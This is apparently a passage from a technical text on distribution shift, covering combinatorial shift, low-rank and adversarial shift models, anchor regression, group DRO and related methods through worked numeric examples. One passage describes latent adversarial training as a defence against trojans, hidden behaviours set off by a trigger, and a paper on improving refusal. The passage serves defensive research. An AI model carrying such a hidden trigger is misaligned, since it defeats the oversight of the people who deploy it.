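Aaronson and colleagues restricted the labelling rule by limiting how many features it uses. Another restriction is to assume that the labels have low rank. This differs from low-rank shift, where the rank describes how the inputs change. Low-rank labels can make it possible to predict the label of a combination that never occurred in training, such as a familiar animal in a setting where no training photograph showed it.

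Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, call this problem combinatorial shift. Each input has two factors, $a$ and $b$. Every value of each factor occurs in training, but some pairs occur only at deployment. For example, a robot may have to handle an object with a new combination of mass and shape. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which no combination of the relevant factors occurs in both training and testing.

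### Filling in a table

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many milliseconds an X-ray exposure takes. It has timed exposures for children on two scanners, but for adults on only one.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 3 |
| Adults | 6 | ? |

On scanner A, adults take three times as long as children. If that ratio is the same on every scanner, the missing time is $6\times3/2=9$. The table then has rank one, because each row is a multiple of the other.

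The bilinear model generalises this. It gives each value of each factor an embedding, which is a list of $r$ numbers, and assumes that the expected label is the inner product of the two embeddings:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,b]=u(a)\cdot v(b)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(a)\,v_i(b).$$

The full table of expected labels then has rank at most $r$. In the example, $r=1$, with $u=1$ for children and 3 for adults, and $v=2$ for scanner A and 3 for scanner B.

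Matrix completion fills in a low-rank table from some of its entries. Much of the theory assumes the missing entries are scattered at random, but in combinatorial shift a whole block is missing.

Density-ratio methods fail here because adults on scanner B never occur in training, so the ratio for that pair is infinite, as it was for the children's films earlier. This happens even when the ratios for adults and for scanner B are small separately. If the three known pairs are equally common in training and all four pairs are equally common at deployment, the share of adults rises from 1/3 to 1/2, a ratio of only 1.5, and so does the share of scanner B. The bilinear model can still predict the exposure time for adults on scanner B because it assumes something about the labels.

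### When the known entries are not enough

With two components, the same three entries no longer determine the fourth. For example, a second component could have $u_2=0$ for children and 1 for adults, and $v_2=0$ for scanner A and $t$ for scanner B. Adding it doesn't change the known times, but the missing one becomes $9+t$, which can be any number because $t$ can be.

One natural possibility is that adults take 4 milliseconds longer than children on every scanner, which would make the missing time 7 milliseconds. This additive rule has two components, since $s(a)+t(b)$ is the inner product of $(s(a),1)$ and $(1,t(b))$. It fits the data as well as the rule that adults take three times as long.

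A larger known block can settle the matter. Consider a rank-two table with three rows and three columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&4\\1&1&3\\3&2&?\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first two rows, the third column equals the first plus twice the second. The same must hold in the last row, so the missing entry is $3+2\times2=7$. In general, if $M_{11}$ is the top-left block and has the same rank as the whole table, the missing block is

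$$M_{22}=M_{21}M_{11}^{+}M_{12},$$

where $M_{11}^{+}$ is the inverse of $M_{11}$, or its pseudo-inverse if it has none.

The formula in effect divides by $M_{11}$, so errors grow when that block is small. In the X-ray table, an error of 0.1 in the entry 2 moves the prediction from 9 to 8.6 or 9.5. If scanner A were ten times as fast, its entries would be 0.2 and 0.6. The missing time would still be 9, but the same error of 0.1 would move the prediction to 6 or 18. With several components, one weak component in the known block is enough to make the errors grow.

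### Conditions for a guarantee

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang divide the values of each factor into a core group and an outer group. In the X-ray table, children and scanner A are the core groups, and adults and scanner B are the outer groups. This gives four blocks of pairs, and only the outer-outer block may be missing from training. They assume two main conditions besides the bilinear model.

The first is coverage. The training data must contain the other three blocks in reasonable proportions, and the deployment data must stay within the four blocks. The second condition compares the embeddings of the two groups. For some finite $\kappa$,

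$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{outer}}[u(a)u(a)^\top]\preceq\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{core}}[u(a)u(a)^\top],$$

and likewise for $v(b)$. This means that in every direction, the mean square of the outer embeddings is at most $\kappa$ times that of the core embeddings. In the X-ray table, $\kappa=9$ is enough, because the squared embedding is 9 for adults and 1 for children. With the faster scanner A, $\kappa$ rises to $3^2/0.2^2=225$, which reflects the greater sensitivity to error. With the hidden second component, no finite $\kappa$ works, since $u_2$ is zero for children but not for adults.

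### Tables with many weak components

Real tables are rarely of exactly low rank. They usually have many components whose strength declines gradually. Earlier results for missing blocks required either exactly low rank, a sharp drop in strength after the first few components, or a very small remainder in every entry. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang allow a gradual decline. If $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the core embeddings, they assume that

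$$\lambda_i\le C\,i^{-(1+\gamma)}$$

for some $\gamma>0$. (They also treat exponential decline, which is easier.)

The obvious method is to fit embeddings with $r$ components by minimising the squared error on the training data. Their bound for this method includes an approximation error of order $r^{6-2\gamma}$, which shrinks as $r$ grows only if $\gamma>3$. If the eigenvalues follow the power law exactly, $\gamma>3$ means that the tenth is less than a ten-thousandth of the first. The bound also requires that the weakest learned component is not much weaker than its true counterpart, and they can't guarantee this in general.

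For example, suppose the true label is 1 for every pair. A learner with two components could give every core value the embedding $(1,0)$ and every outer value $(1,1)$. The inner product is then 1 in all three training blocks, so the training error is zero. In the missing block the inner product is 2, so the learner predicts an interaction between outer values that doesn't exist.

Their second method avoids this by training in two stages:

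1. Fit embeddings with many more components than necessary.
2. Use unlabelled pairs from the core block to measure how strong each component is there.
3. Discard the weak components, making the cut where the strength drops clearly.
4. Train smaller embeddings that fit the labelled training data and also agree with the reduced predictor on the core block.

In the example, the invented component is zero throughout the core block, so step 3 removes it. With enough data and suitable settings, the remaining approximation error is of order $r^{-2\gamma}$, where $r$ is now the largest number of components the method may keep. For every $\gamma>0$, this error falls to zero as $r$ grows. With $\gamma=1$, raising $r$ from 10 to 100 reduces it by a factor of 100.

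The analysis of step 3 uses a new bound on how much an error in a table changes the table's best approximation with $k$ components. The standard argument divides the error by the gap between singular values, $\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}$, whereas the new bound divides it by the relative gap, $(\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1})/\sigma_k$. If $\sigma_k=2^{-k}$, the gap at $k=10$ is about 0.0005 but the relative gap is 0.5. The new bound still requires the error to be smaller than $\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}$.

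The work includes no experiments. The required sample sizes are polynomials with unspecified exponents, so a hospital couldn't use the theorem to decide how many films to collect. It is still unknown whether the results extend to more general patterns of missing pairs.

### Which of two factors matters more

Sometimes every pair occurs in training but one factor shifts much more than the other. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, study this case for additive labels, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,b]=s(a)+t(b)$, where $s$ comes from a simpler class of functions than $t$. They find that, under covariate shift, ordinary training is less sensitive to shifts in $a$ than to shifts in $b$.

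Let $\nu_{ab}$ be the largest density ratio for pairs and $\nu_b$ the largest for $b$ alone. Let $E$ be the excess training risk, meaning the expected squared error beyond that of the best predictor, and $E_s$ the part of it due to errors in $s$. The standard bound on the excess risk at deployment is $\nu_{ab}E$. Theirs is

$$2\,(\nu_{ab}\,E_s+\nu_b\,E).$$

With $\nu_{ab}=50$, $\nu_b=2$, $E=0.01$ and $E_s=0.0001$, the standard bound is 0.5 and the new one is 0.05.

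The improvement depends on $E_s$ being small. Simple functions need less data to learn, and Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues show that the error in learning $t$ adds to $E_s$ only in proportion to its square. For one rich class of functions, the error in $t$ falls like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ examples, so its contribution to $E_s$ falls like $n^{-1/2}$. With a million examples, the error in $t$ is about 0.03 and its contribution is about 0.001, ignoring constants. When the two factors are correlated, the data can't fully separate $s$ from $t$. $E_s$ therefore leaves out errors in $s$ that can be predicted from $b$, and the theorem assumes that $t$ is flexible enough to correct them.

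They also tested neural networks. They called a factor simpler if a prediction task involving it had a lower error on new data without shift, and then changed the distribution of one factor at a time.

| Task | Simpler factor | More complex factor |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the sum of two random functions | Input with fewer dimensions or a smaller function | The other input |
| Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Background | Type of bird |
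| Detect whether a face has either or exactly one of two attributes | Baldness | Big lips |
| Push an object with a simulated robot arm | Mass of the object | Damping of the arm's joints |

In each case, performance fell less when the simpler factor shifted. Results were similar for satellite images and a second pair of facial attributes. The "exactly one" task is not additive, so the pattern seems to extend beyond the theorem. The bird experiment is weaker evidence because the type of bird is also the label, so changing its frequency breaks the covariate-shift assumption.

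A shift in the simpler factor can still be harmful, even though sensitivity to it is lower. For example, the ordinarily trained Waterbirds network in the previous section did badly on its worst combination of bird and background.

### Interactions that training never showed

The bilinear prediction fails if two factors interact only in the missing block. The hidden component $t$ in the X-ray table was such an interaction, and no method can reliably predict its effect, because the training data are the same for every $t$. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang use an example like this to show that their condition on the embeddings is necessary.

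For example, scanner B might have an automatic mode that doubles the exposure for large patients. The hospital couldn't detect this from its data, because it has used scanner B only for children. The hospital could test the rank-one assumption on a third scanner used for both children and adults. If exposures there were 4 milliseconds for children and 12 for adults, the ratio would again be three, as the assumption predicts. An adult exposure of 20 milliseconds would refute the assumption. But even many successful tests on other scanners can't rule out an interaction specific to scanner B.

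Later work looks for a similar structure inside trained vision models. Suppose the representation of a photograph is the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the setting. Then

$$\phi(\text{cow, beach})=\phi(\text{cow, field})+\phi(\text{camel, beach})-\phi(\text{camel, field}),$$

which is the additive rule from the X-ray table applied to every coordinate. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that models which handle new combinations well have highly linear representations of this kind. It isn't enough that one can decode the object and the setting from the representation. A classifier may read "cow" correctly in the settings it was trained on and still fail in a new one, if the setting changes how the representation encodes cows.

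The paper proves that if the structure is exactly linear, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is right on all the others. With ten objects and ten settings, 20 of the 100 pairs would be enough for the remaining 80. One combination per value would not be enough, because if cows appear only in fields and fields contain only cows, the classifier can't separate the cow vector from the field vector.

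*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that linear structure is necessary as well as useful, and that the vectors for different factors must be perpendicular. These two properties would also make a shift in setting low-rank. A change from field to beach would move every animal's representation by the same vector, and a classifier could ignore that direction without losing information about the animal. This would also fail if animal and setting interacted, because the change would then move different animals in different directions.

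## The two models compared on one predictor, and combined

Both models can describe a change in the representation that a linear predictor uses, so we can compare them on one example. Suppose a predictor estimates the severity of a patient's pneumonia from a vector $\phi$ of 100 features. In the training data the features are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The true severity is $y=w\cdot\phi+\eta$, where $w$ has length 1 and $\eta$ is unpredictable noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The best linear predictor uses the weights $w$ and has a training squared error of 0.25. Always predicting the average severity would give an error of 1.25.

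A new scanner adds the same vector $\delta$, of length 2, to every patient's representation. The patients are as ill as before, so the labels stay the same. A shift of this length is easy to overlook because, if spread evenly over the 100 features, it moves each by only a fifth of its standard deviation.

### What the same shift costs

The prediction changes by $w\cdot\delta$, so the predictor's error on a patient is now $w\cdot\delta-\eta$. Squaring this gives $(w\cdot\delta)^2-2(w\cdot\delta)\eta+\eta^2$, and the middle term averages to zero. The expected squared error is therefore

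$$0.25+(w\cdot\delta)^2.$$

Only the part of the shift that lies along $w$ raises the error. An adversary who knows $w$ chooses $\delta=2w$ and raises the error to 4.25. If the scanner instead shifts the representation in a random direction, the squared length of 4 is spread over 100 dimensions. On average, $(w\cdot\delta)^2$ is $4/100$ and the error is 0.29.

Under the low-rank model, the shift must stay inside a subspace $U$. Suppose $U$ has two dimensions and contains half of the squared length of $w$. The worst shift inside $U$ points along the projection of $w$ onto $U$, giving $(w\cdot\delta)^2=4\times0.5=2$ and an error of 2.25. A two-dimensional subspace chosen without regard to $w$ would contain only 2% of the squared length on average, and its worst shift would give an error of 0.33. The example uses half because a low-rank shift is a serious problem only when it disturbs features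 the predictor relies on.

An adversary who acts on each patient separately can do more harm than any common shift, because it can push each prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. Every absolute error grows by 2. If the noise is normal, the average of $|\eta|$ is about 0.40, and the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(|\eta|+2)^2\big]=0.25+4\times0.40+4\approx5.85.$$

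### Weights suited to each model

A designer who expects a shift may prefer weights $v$ other than $w$. The error then also includes a cost for departing from the best training weights:

$$0.25+\|v-w\|^2+(v\cdot\delta)^2.$$

If the shift can be in any direction, the worst value of the last term is $4\|v\|^2$. The sum is then smallest when $v=w/5$, which shrinks every weight to a fifth of its original value. The error is 0.89 without any shift and 1.05 under the worst shift.

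If the shift has to stay in $U$, only the part of $v$ inside $U$ needs to shrink. The error is then 0.57 without a shift and 0.65 at worst. The designer can also give $U$ no weight, which makes the error 0.75 for every shift inside $U$, however long. The table compares these choices for a shift of length 2. "Outside $U$" means at right angles to it.

| Weights | No shift | Random direction | Worst inside $U$ | Worst outside $U$ | Worst of all |
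|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.29 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.25 |
| All shrunk to a fifth | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Shrunk only along $U$ | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 2.57 | 2.65 |
| $U$ deleted | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Against a random shift, the original weights perform much better than the other three. Protecting against the worst direction more than triples the error on unshifted data, and it has no benefit when the designer's shifts are not aimed at the predictor.

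The choice between shrinking everything and shrinking along $U$ depends on how confident the designer is that the shift lies inside $U$. If the shift is the worst one outside $U$ with probability $p$, and otherwise the worst one inside $U$, shrinking along $U$ has the lower expected error when $p < 1/6$. Deletion is better than shrinking along $U$ only for shifts inside $U$ that might be longer than 3.

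The number of dimensions of $U$ appears nowhere in these figures. If $U$ contains a share $q$ of the squared length of $w$ and the shift has length at most $s$, the best achievable worst-case error is

$$0.25+q\,\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

The rank still matters indirectly, because a low-rank subspace usually contains a small share of $w$ and takes fewer environments to learn. But a designer who already knows $U$ gains from knowing it only to the extent that the useful features lie outside $U$.

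The two models can also be combined in one shift set, by allowing long shifts inside $U$ and short ones outside. Write $\delta_U$ for the part of the shift inside $U$ and $\delta_\perp$ for the rest, and require

$$\frac{\|\delta_U\|^2}{2^2}+\frac{\|\delta_\perp\|^2}{0.5^2}\le1.$$

The best weights shrink to a fifth inside $U$ and to four fifths outside it. Their error is 0.59 without a shift and at worst 0.75 over this set. If a shift of length 2 falls outside $U$, their error is at most 1.87, compared with 2.57 for weights shrunk only along $U$.

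The adversary who acts on each patient separately requires a more drastic response. With a budget of 2 and normally distributed features, no linear predictor does better than predicting the average for everyone, which gives an error of 1.25. Shrinking the weights to a fifth still leaves an error of about 1.65.

### Anchor regression

In the example the designer simply knew $U$. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, estimate the directions from differences between environments and leave the user to choose the size of the shift. An anchor $A$ is a variable that influences the data from outside, such as the hospital a patient came from. Let $P_A$ be the operation that replaces a quantity by its best linear prediction from the anchor. With hospitals as anchors, this is the quantity's average in each hospital. For features and labels with overall mean zero,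 anchor regression chooses the weights $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\big((I-P_A)(Y-X\cdot b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\big(P_A(Y-X\cdot b)\big)^2\big].$$

The first term measures how much prediction errors vary within hospitals, and the second measures how much the average error varies between hospitals. With $\gamma=1$, their sum is the ordinary least squares objective. A larger $\gamma$ more heavily penalises a predictor that is systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another. To fit the predictor, one multiplies the hospital averages of all variables by $\sqrt\gamma$, keeps each patient's deviation from the hospital average unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares.

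The guarantee concerns linear systems in which the anchor shifts the variables by $MA$ for some matrix $M$. For every $b$, the objective above equals the largest squared error over all new environments whose shift $\nu$ satisfies

$$\nu\nu^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}_P[AA^\top]\,M^\top.$$

This condition limits the shift to the directions in which the anchor already moved the training data. In those directions, the shift can be up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as the typical shift between training environments.

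In the scanner example, anchor regression recovers the weights that shrink only along $U$. Suppose the training data come from four equal-sized hospitals, whose means lie at $+\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$ along each of two perpendicular directions of $U$. Pooled least squares already halves the weights inside $U$, and setting $\gamma=4$ shrinks them to a fifth of their original size. The guarantee then covers exactly the shifts inside $U$ of length up to 2, with a worst-case error of 0.65.

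Rothenhäusler and colleagues' own example differs in that the shift also changes the label. A feature $X$ raises the label $Y$ by 1 for every unit, but a hidden variable $H$ raises both:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

Here $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the other variables are independent and normal with variance 1. At deployment, a fixed shift $t$ replaces $A$. A predictor with coefficient $b$ then has expected squared error

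$$(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+t^2(1-b)^2.$$

The table works this out for four coefficients.

| Method | $b$ | $t=0$ | $t=1.8$ | $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore differences between hospitals ($\gamma=0$) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

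The causal coefficient is the true effect of $X$ on $Y$. Its error is 5 for every shift in $X$, even when nothing has shifted. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, and it has a lower error than the causal coefficient for shifts up to about 3.5.

The causal coefficient protects only against shifts in $X$. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable, the causal coefficient did worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. Anchor regression can also protect against shifts in hidden variables and in the label, as long as the anchor moved them in training.

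Econometricians have had similar formulas, called k-class estimators, since the 1950s. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, proves that these estimators have the same kind of robustness to bounded changes in outside variables. The user still has to choose $\gamma$. The training environments supply the directions and a unit of size, but the user must judge whether the next hospital will differ, say, twice as much as the previous ones.

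### Parametric robustness sets

Anchor regression needs a linear system and squared error. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) drops both restrictions, but it evaluates a finished predictor rather than training one. The user names the mechanisms that could change and describes each change with a few parameters. In one example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. One parameter changes the log-odds that a healthy patient gets the test, and another does the same for sick patients. Everything else keeps its training distribution.

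The parameters form a vector $\delta$, and the shift set contains every distribution with $\|\delta\|\le\lambda$. The adversary can therefore shift the distribution only by a limited amount, and only along directions that the user fixed beforehand. These are directions of change in the distribution of patients, whereas those of $U$ are directions in the representation. Without the limit on size, the worst case in the laboratory example is that doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, which no hospital would do.

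Searching for the worst $\delta$ is hard in general, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

They estimate $g$ and $H$ from the training distribution alone. For a change in patients' average age, for example, $g$ is the covariance between the loss and age, divided by the standard deviation of age. If older patients have higher losses, an older population raises the expected loss. A computer can quickly find the worst $\delta$ for a quadratic function, even when the function has several peaks. The approximation is exact for anchor regression and for the scanner, where the error is $0.25+(w\cdot\delta)^2$.

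Their main experiment used artificial photographs of faces. A generator drew the images from a list of attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, and a network learned to classify gender from them. The shift had 31 parameters, which changed how often each attribute occurs given others. With a budget of 2, the worst shift the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical case, the share of older women who are bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. With a budget of 8, accuracy fell by 23 points on average.

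Thams and colleagues also drew 400 random shifts of the same size as the worst one with budget 2, and all 400 did less damage. In the scanner example, the worst direction added 100 times as much error as a random one, because the error depends on the square of a single component out of 100. With 31 parameters and a roughly linear effect, a random shift should typically do about $1/\sqrt{31}$, or 18%, of the worst damage. So the gap between worst and typical damage is smaller when the adversary has fewer directions to choose from, though it is still large.

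They also searched for the worst shift by reweighting the data directly. That search was slower and found milder shifts. The reweighted data gave an estimated accuracy of 82.1% under these shifts, but the true accuracy was 88.9%. The search had evidently picked shifts for which the estimate was badly wrong, which is a risk for any method that looks for the highest or lowest value of a noisy estimate.

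The method covers only changes that the user thought of and has data on. In the face experiment, it could represent more bald women, but not a camera that makes everyone look different. Thams and colleagues warn that a small worst-case loss can give false confidence when the method leaves out such changes.

### When the label moves with the features

In the scanner example, deleting $U$ gave up some accuracy but was safe because the labels stayed the same. Suppose instead that the shift of length 2 inside $U$ reflects a real change, because the new hospital's patients are more severely ill, and that severity is still $w\cdot\phi+\eta$ with the shifted features. The original weights then keep their error of 0.25, while a predictor without $U$ misses the change and its error can reach 2.75. The designer can't tell from the low rank which situation applies, and without knowing this, can make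 the wrong choice about deleting $U$ even when $U$ itself is known.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, assume that labels do follow the shifted quantities. In their model, a patient has underlying features $\varepsilon$ with mean $b_e$ in environment $e$, the label depends on $\beta\cdot\varepsilon$ everywhere, and the network observes $A_e\varepsilon$, where the matrix $A_e$ can differ between environments. Their method, called DARE, has three steps:

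1. In each training environment, rescale the observed features so that they have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
2. Fit one linear classifier to the rescaled data from all environments, on the condition that the mean of each environment has no effect on the prediction.
3. In a new environment, rescale the features with the average of the training adjustments, and apply the classifier.

Step 2 removes the subspace in which the means differ, whereas step 1 adjusts for differences in covariance by rescaling. If a direction's variance differs between hospitals, DARE brings it to a common scale and keeps it, but invariant methods would discard it.

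The theory allows an adversary to change the data arbitrarily in the directions in which the training means already differed, apart from a limit $\rho$ on the length of the new mean. In all other directions, the error of the averaged adjustment has to stay within bounds. When the two sets of directions do not mix, the largest excess squared error of DARE is

$$(1+\rho^2)\,\|\beta\|^2,$$

and no predictor has a smaller one. (For classification, this is the squared error in the log-odds.)

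In the worst case, DARE does no better than ignoring the patient and always predicting zero. The zero predictor has an excess error of $\|\beta\|^2+(\beta\cdot b)^2$, where $b$ is the new mean, and the largest value of this is also $(1+\rho^2)\|\beta\|^2$. The two match because the bound on the other directions only requires the true weights to do better there than zero, and the adversary can get arbitrarily close to that limit. The case for DARE therefore has to rely on milder shifts, such as those where the averaged adjustment is exactly right in the other directions. DARE then loses only the part of $\beta$ that it removed, and $\|\beta\|^2$ in the worst-case formula becomes the squared length of that part.

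The experiments support it to some extent. On fine-tuned features from standard benchmarks with several environments, DARE matched or beat earlier methods. Leaving out either the rescaling or the condition on the means lowered accuracy. Estimating the new environment's mean in advance did considerably worse than making the prediction independent of it.

A simpler experiment in the same work bears on all methods that change only the last layer. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, froze its features and fitted a new linear classifier on data that included labelled examples from the test environment. Its accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than that of the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a network trained entirely with such examples. The features were evidently good enough for some linear classifier to work in the test environment, so the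 hard part is finding that classifier without labels from there.

### Mixtures of known groups

Group DRO, which appeared earlier as a training method for Waterbirds, also confines an adversary to a few directions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, such as waterbirds on land. The shift set contains every mixture of them:

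$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}.$$

The risk under a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The adversary's best choice is therefore to put all the weight on the group with the highest risk, and training against it means minimising the highest group risk.

The mean representation of a mixture is the same weighted average of the group means, so, as with environments earlier, it can move along at most $m-1$ directions, which are fixed before training. Unlike anchor regression, group DRO considers only mixtures of the observed groups. With the four hospitals of the scanner example as groups, no mixture has a mean further than $\sqrt2$ from the centre. If $w$ lies equally along the two directions of $U$, group DRO halves the weights inside $U$, and the error is 0.50 in each of the four hospitals. At a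 fifth hospital with a shift of length 2 inside $U$, the error can reach 0.88, compared with 0.65 for anchor regression with $\gamma=4$. However, group DRO works with any loss and any network, and the groups can differ in more than their means.

Group DRO may change little when a model fits every training example, as in Zhai's demonstration with handwritten digits. Sagawa and colleagues found that it reliably helped large networks only if they kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for instance by stopping training early. The table gives accuracy on new data from the worst group.

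| Dataset | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping without group DRO worked very badly on Waterbirds. When a network can't fit all the training images, it fails first on the rarest kinds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Group DRO shifts the errors to other images. Average accuracy fell by about 1 to 3 points.

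Even then, a guarantee for the training groups may not hold on new data from the same groups. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty on the weights, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, so that training puts more emphasis on small groups.

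### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training takes the adversary of ordinary adversarial training and lets it act on a hidden layer. If $\phi$ is the part of the network up to that layer and $h$ the rest, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(h(\phi(X)+\delta),Y\big)\Big].$$

The idea was first used to strengthen image classifiers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks trained against perturbed images were still highly vulnerable to small changes in their hidden layers, and that training against those changes as well made the whole network more robust.

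Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use latent adversarial training against failures that developers can't anticipate (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*). These include trojans (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger in the input sets off) and types of attack that were absent from training. Nobody can search all inputs for an unknown trigger, but any trigger has to act through the hidden layers, where the network represents inputs in a more compressed and abstract form. An adversary that perturbs those layers may be able to set off the bad behaviour directly, and training can then remove it without anyone finding the trigger.

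This shift set is a ball, so it belongs to the adversarial model even though it describes shifts in the representation. The adversary can use every direction of the hidden layer and chooses a new shift after each weight update. If the 100 features of the scanner example are a hidden layer, this is the adversary that chooses a shift for each patient separately. In that example, a budget of 2 made every linear predictor worse than a constant. With a budget of 0.2, the best weights are about nine tenths of the original ones. The budget therefore has to be small compared with the differences between patients that the predictor needs.

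*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version that directs the perturbation towards a particular harmful behaviour. This restricts the adversary's goal, but the perturbation can still point in any direction. Restricting $\delta$ to a subspace $U$ in the formula above would instead give a deep-network counterpart of shrinking the weights only along $U$. The designer would first have to learn $U$ from several environments, as the methods for recovering a shift subspace do.

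### Attacks that share a direction

Perturbations of thousands of separate inputs can cluster in a few directions. For the linear pneumonia detector, they all lay on one line. Even if the designer deletes those directions, the predictor may not be safe.

The scanner example shows why this can fail. The adversary who treats each patient separately adds either $2w$ or $-2w$. Because the two signs are equally common, the mean of the features doesn't change, and their covariance changes by $4ww^\top$, which has rank one. A designer can block the attack by deleting this direction, but it contains all of $w$, so the model can then predict only the average, with an error of 1.25. In the earlier formula, $U$ has the lowest possible rank, but $q=1$, the worst possible share.

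Redundant features make the difference between the models clearer. Suppose the representation contains every feature twice and the original predictor uses only the first copy. The attack then lies along $w$ in the first copy. The designer deletes that direction and retrains, and the new predictor uses the second copy with an error of 0.25, as before. If the original shift came from a fault that affects only the first copy, this solves the problem. If it came from an adversary, the adversary moves to the second copy and the error is 4.25 again. The perturbations had rank one both times, so no measurement on the first attack could have distinguished the two cases.

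A better test is to delete the directions, retrain, and let the adversary attack again with the same budget. If the new attack does as much damage along new directions, the earlier clustering reflected what that predictor relied on. If the damage stays small, the weakness was confined to a few directions, at least for the attacks the tester can find. Spreading the weight over both copies helps somewhat, since the adversary can then raise the error only to 2.25, but it does so by shortening the weight vector, as adversarial training does.

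### A shift aimed at one model

Conversely, an adversary can design a shift that hardly affects most predictors. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case in a network with one hidden layer. The weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights out of it. Two large networks with different random weights have nearly the same error on the training distribution, but the functions they compute differ about as much as that error permits.

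D'Amour and colleagues then added one small vector, chosen to harm the first network, to every input. For inputs with 80 dimensions, the first network's error roughly tripled, while the second network's error barely changed under the same shift.

This rank-one shift is adversarial for the first network because it was chosen after that network was known, but for the second network it is much like a shift in a random direction. Whether a shift is adversarial therefore depends on the predictor as well as the shift, and can't be determined from the two distributions alone.

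This can't happen in the scanner example, because the best weights there are unique and any well-trained predictor has the same weak direction. It requires underspecification, where many different predictors fit the training distribution equally well. Suppose the representation has another 10,000 features that are always zero in training. Their weights never affect a training prediction, so training leaves them at their random starting values. Suppose these leftover weights have a total length of 1. A shift of length 2 along the first predictor's leftover weights raises its error to 4.25, but it raises the error of a second predictor with a different random start by only $4/10{,}000$ on average. Averaging 100 such predictors would also help, because their leftover weights mostly cancel. Even a shift of length 2 along the average's own leftover weights would then add only about 0.04 to its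 error.

In this linear example, a slight penalty on the weights would remove the problem. Such a penalty is not enough in the random-feature network, because the arbitrary part is in the fixed first layer. D'Amour and colleagues used the smallest output weights that fit the data, and the vulnerable direction remained.

Shifts that no adversary chose can also affect equally good predictors very differently. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data on British people. Many genetic variants are nearly interchangeable in that population, and each predictor used a different selection of them. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British people, but their errors varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that did best on British data helped little with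 the other groups. For a network, they similarly recommend training it several times with different random seeds and comparing the versions on shifted data. If the results vary widely, the harm from the shift depends partly on arbitrary choices in training, and a test of one version is a poor guide to how another will perform.

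## Which model fits the shifts seen in practice

The scanner example assumed a shift and worked out how much it would worsen predictions. Learning which assumption describes real shifts requires comparing data from before and after them. The adversarial and low-rank models predict different changes in that data.

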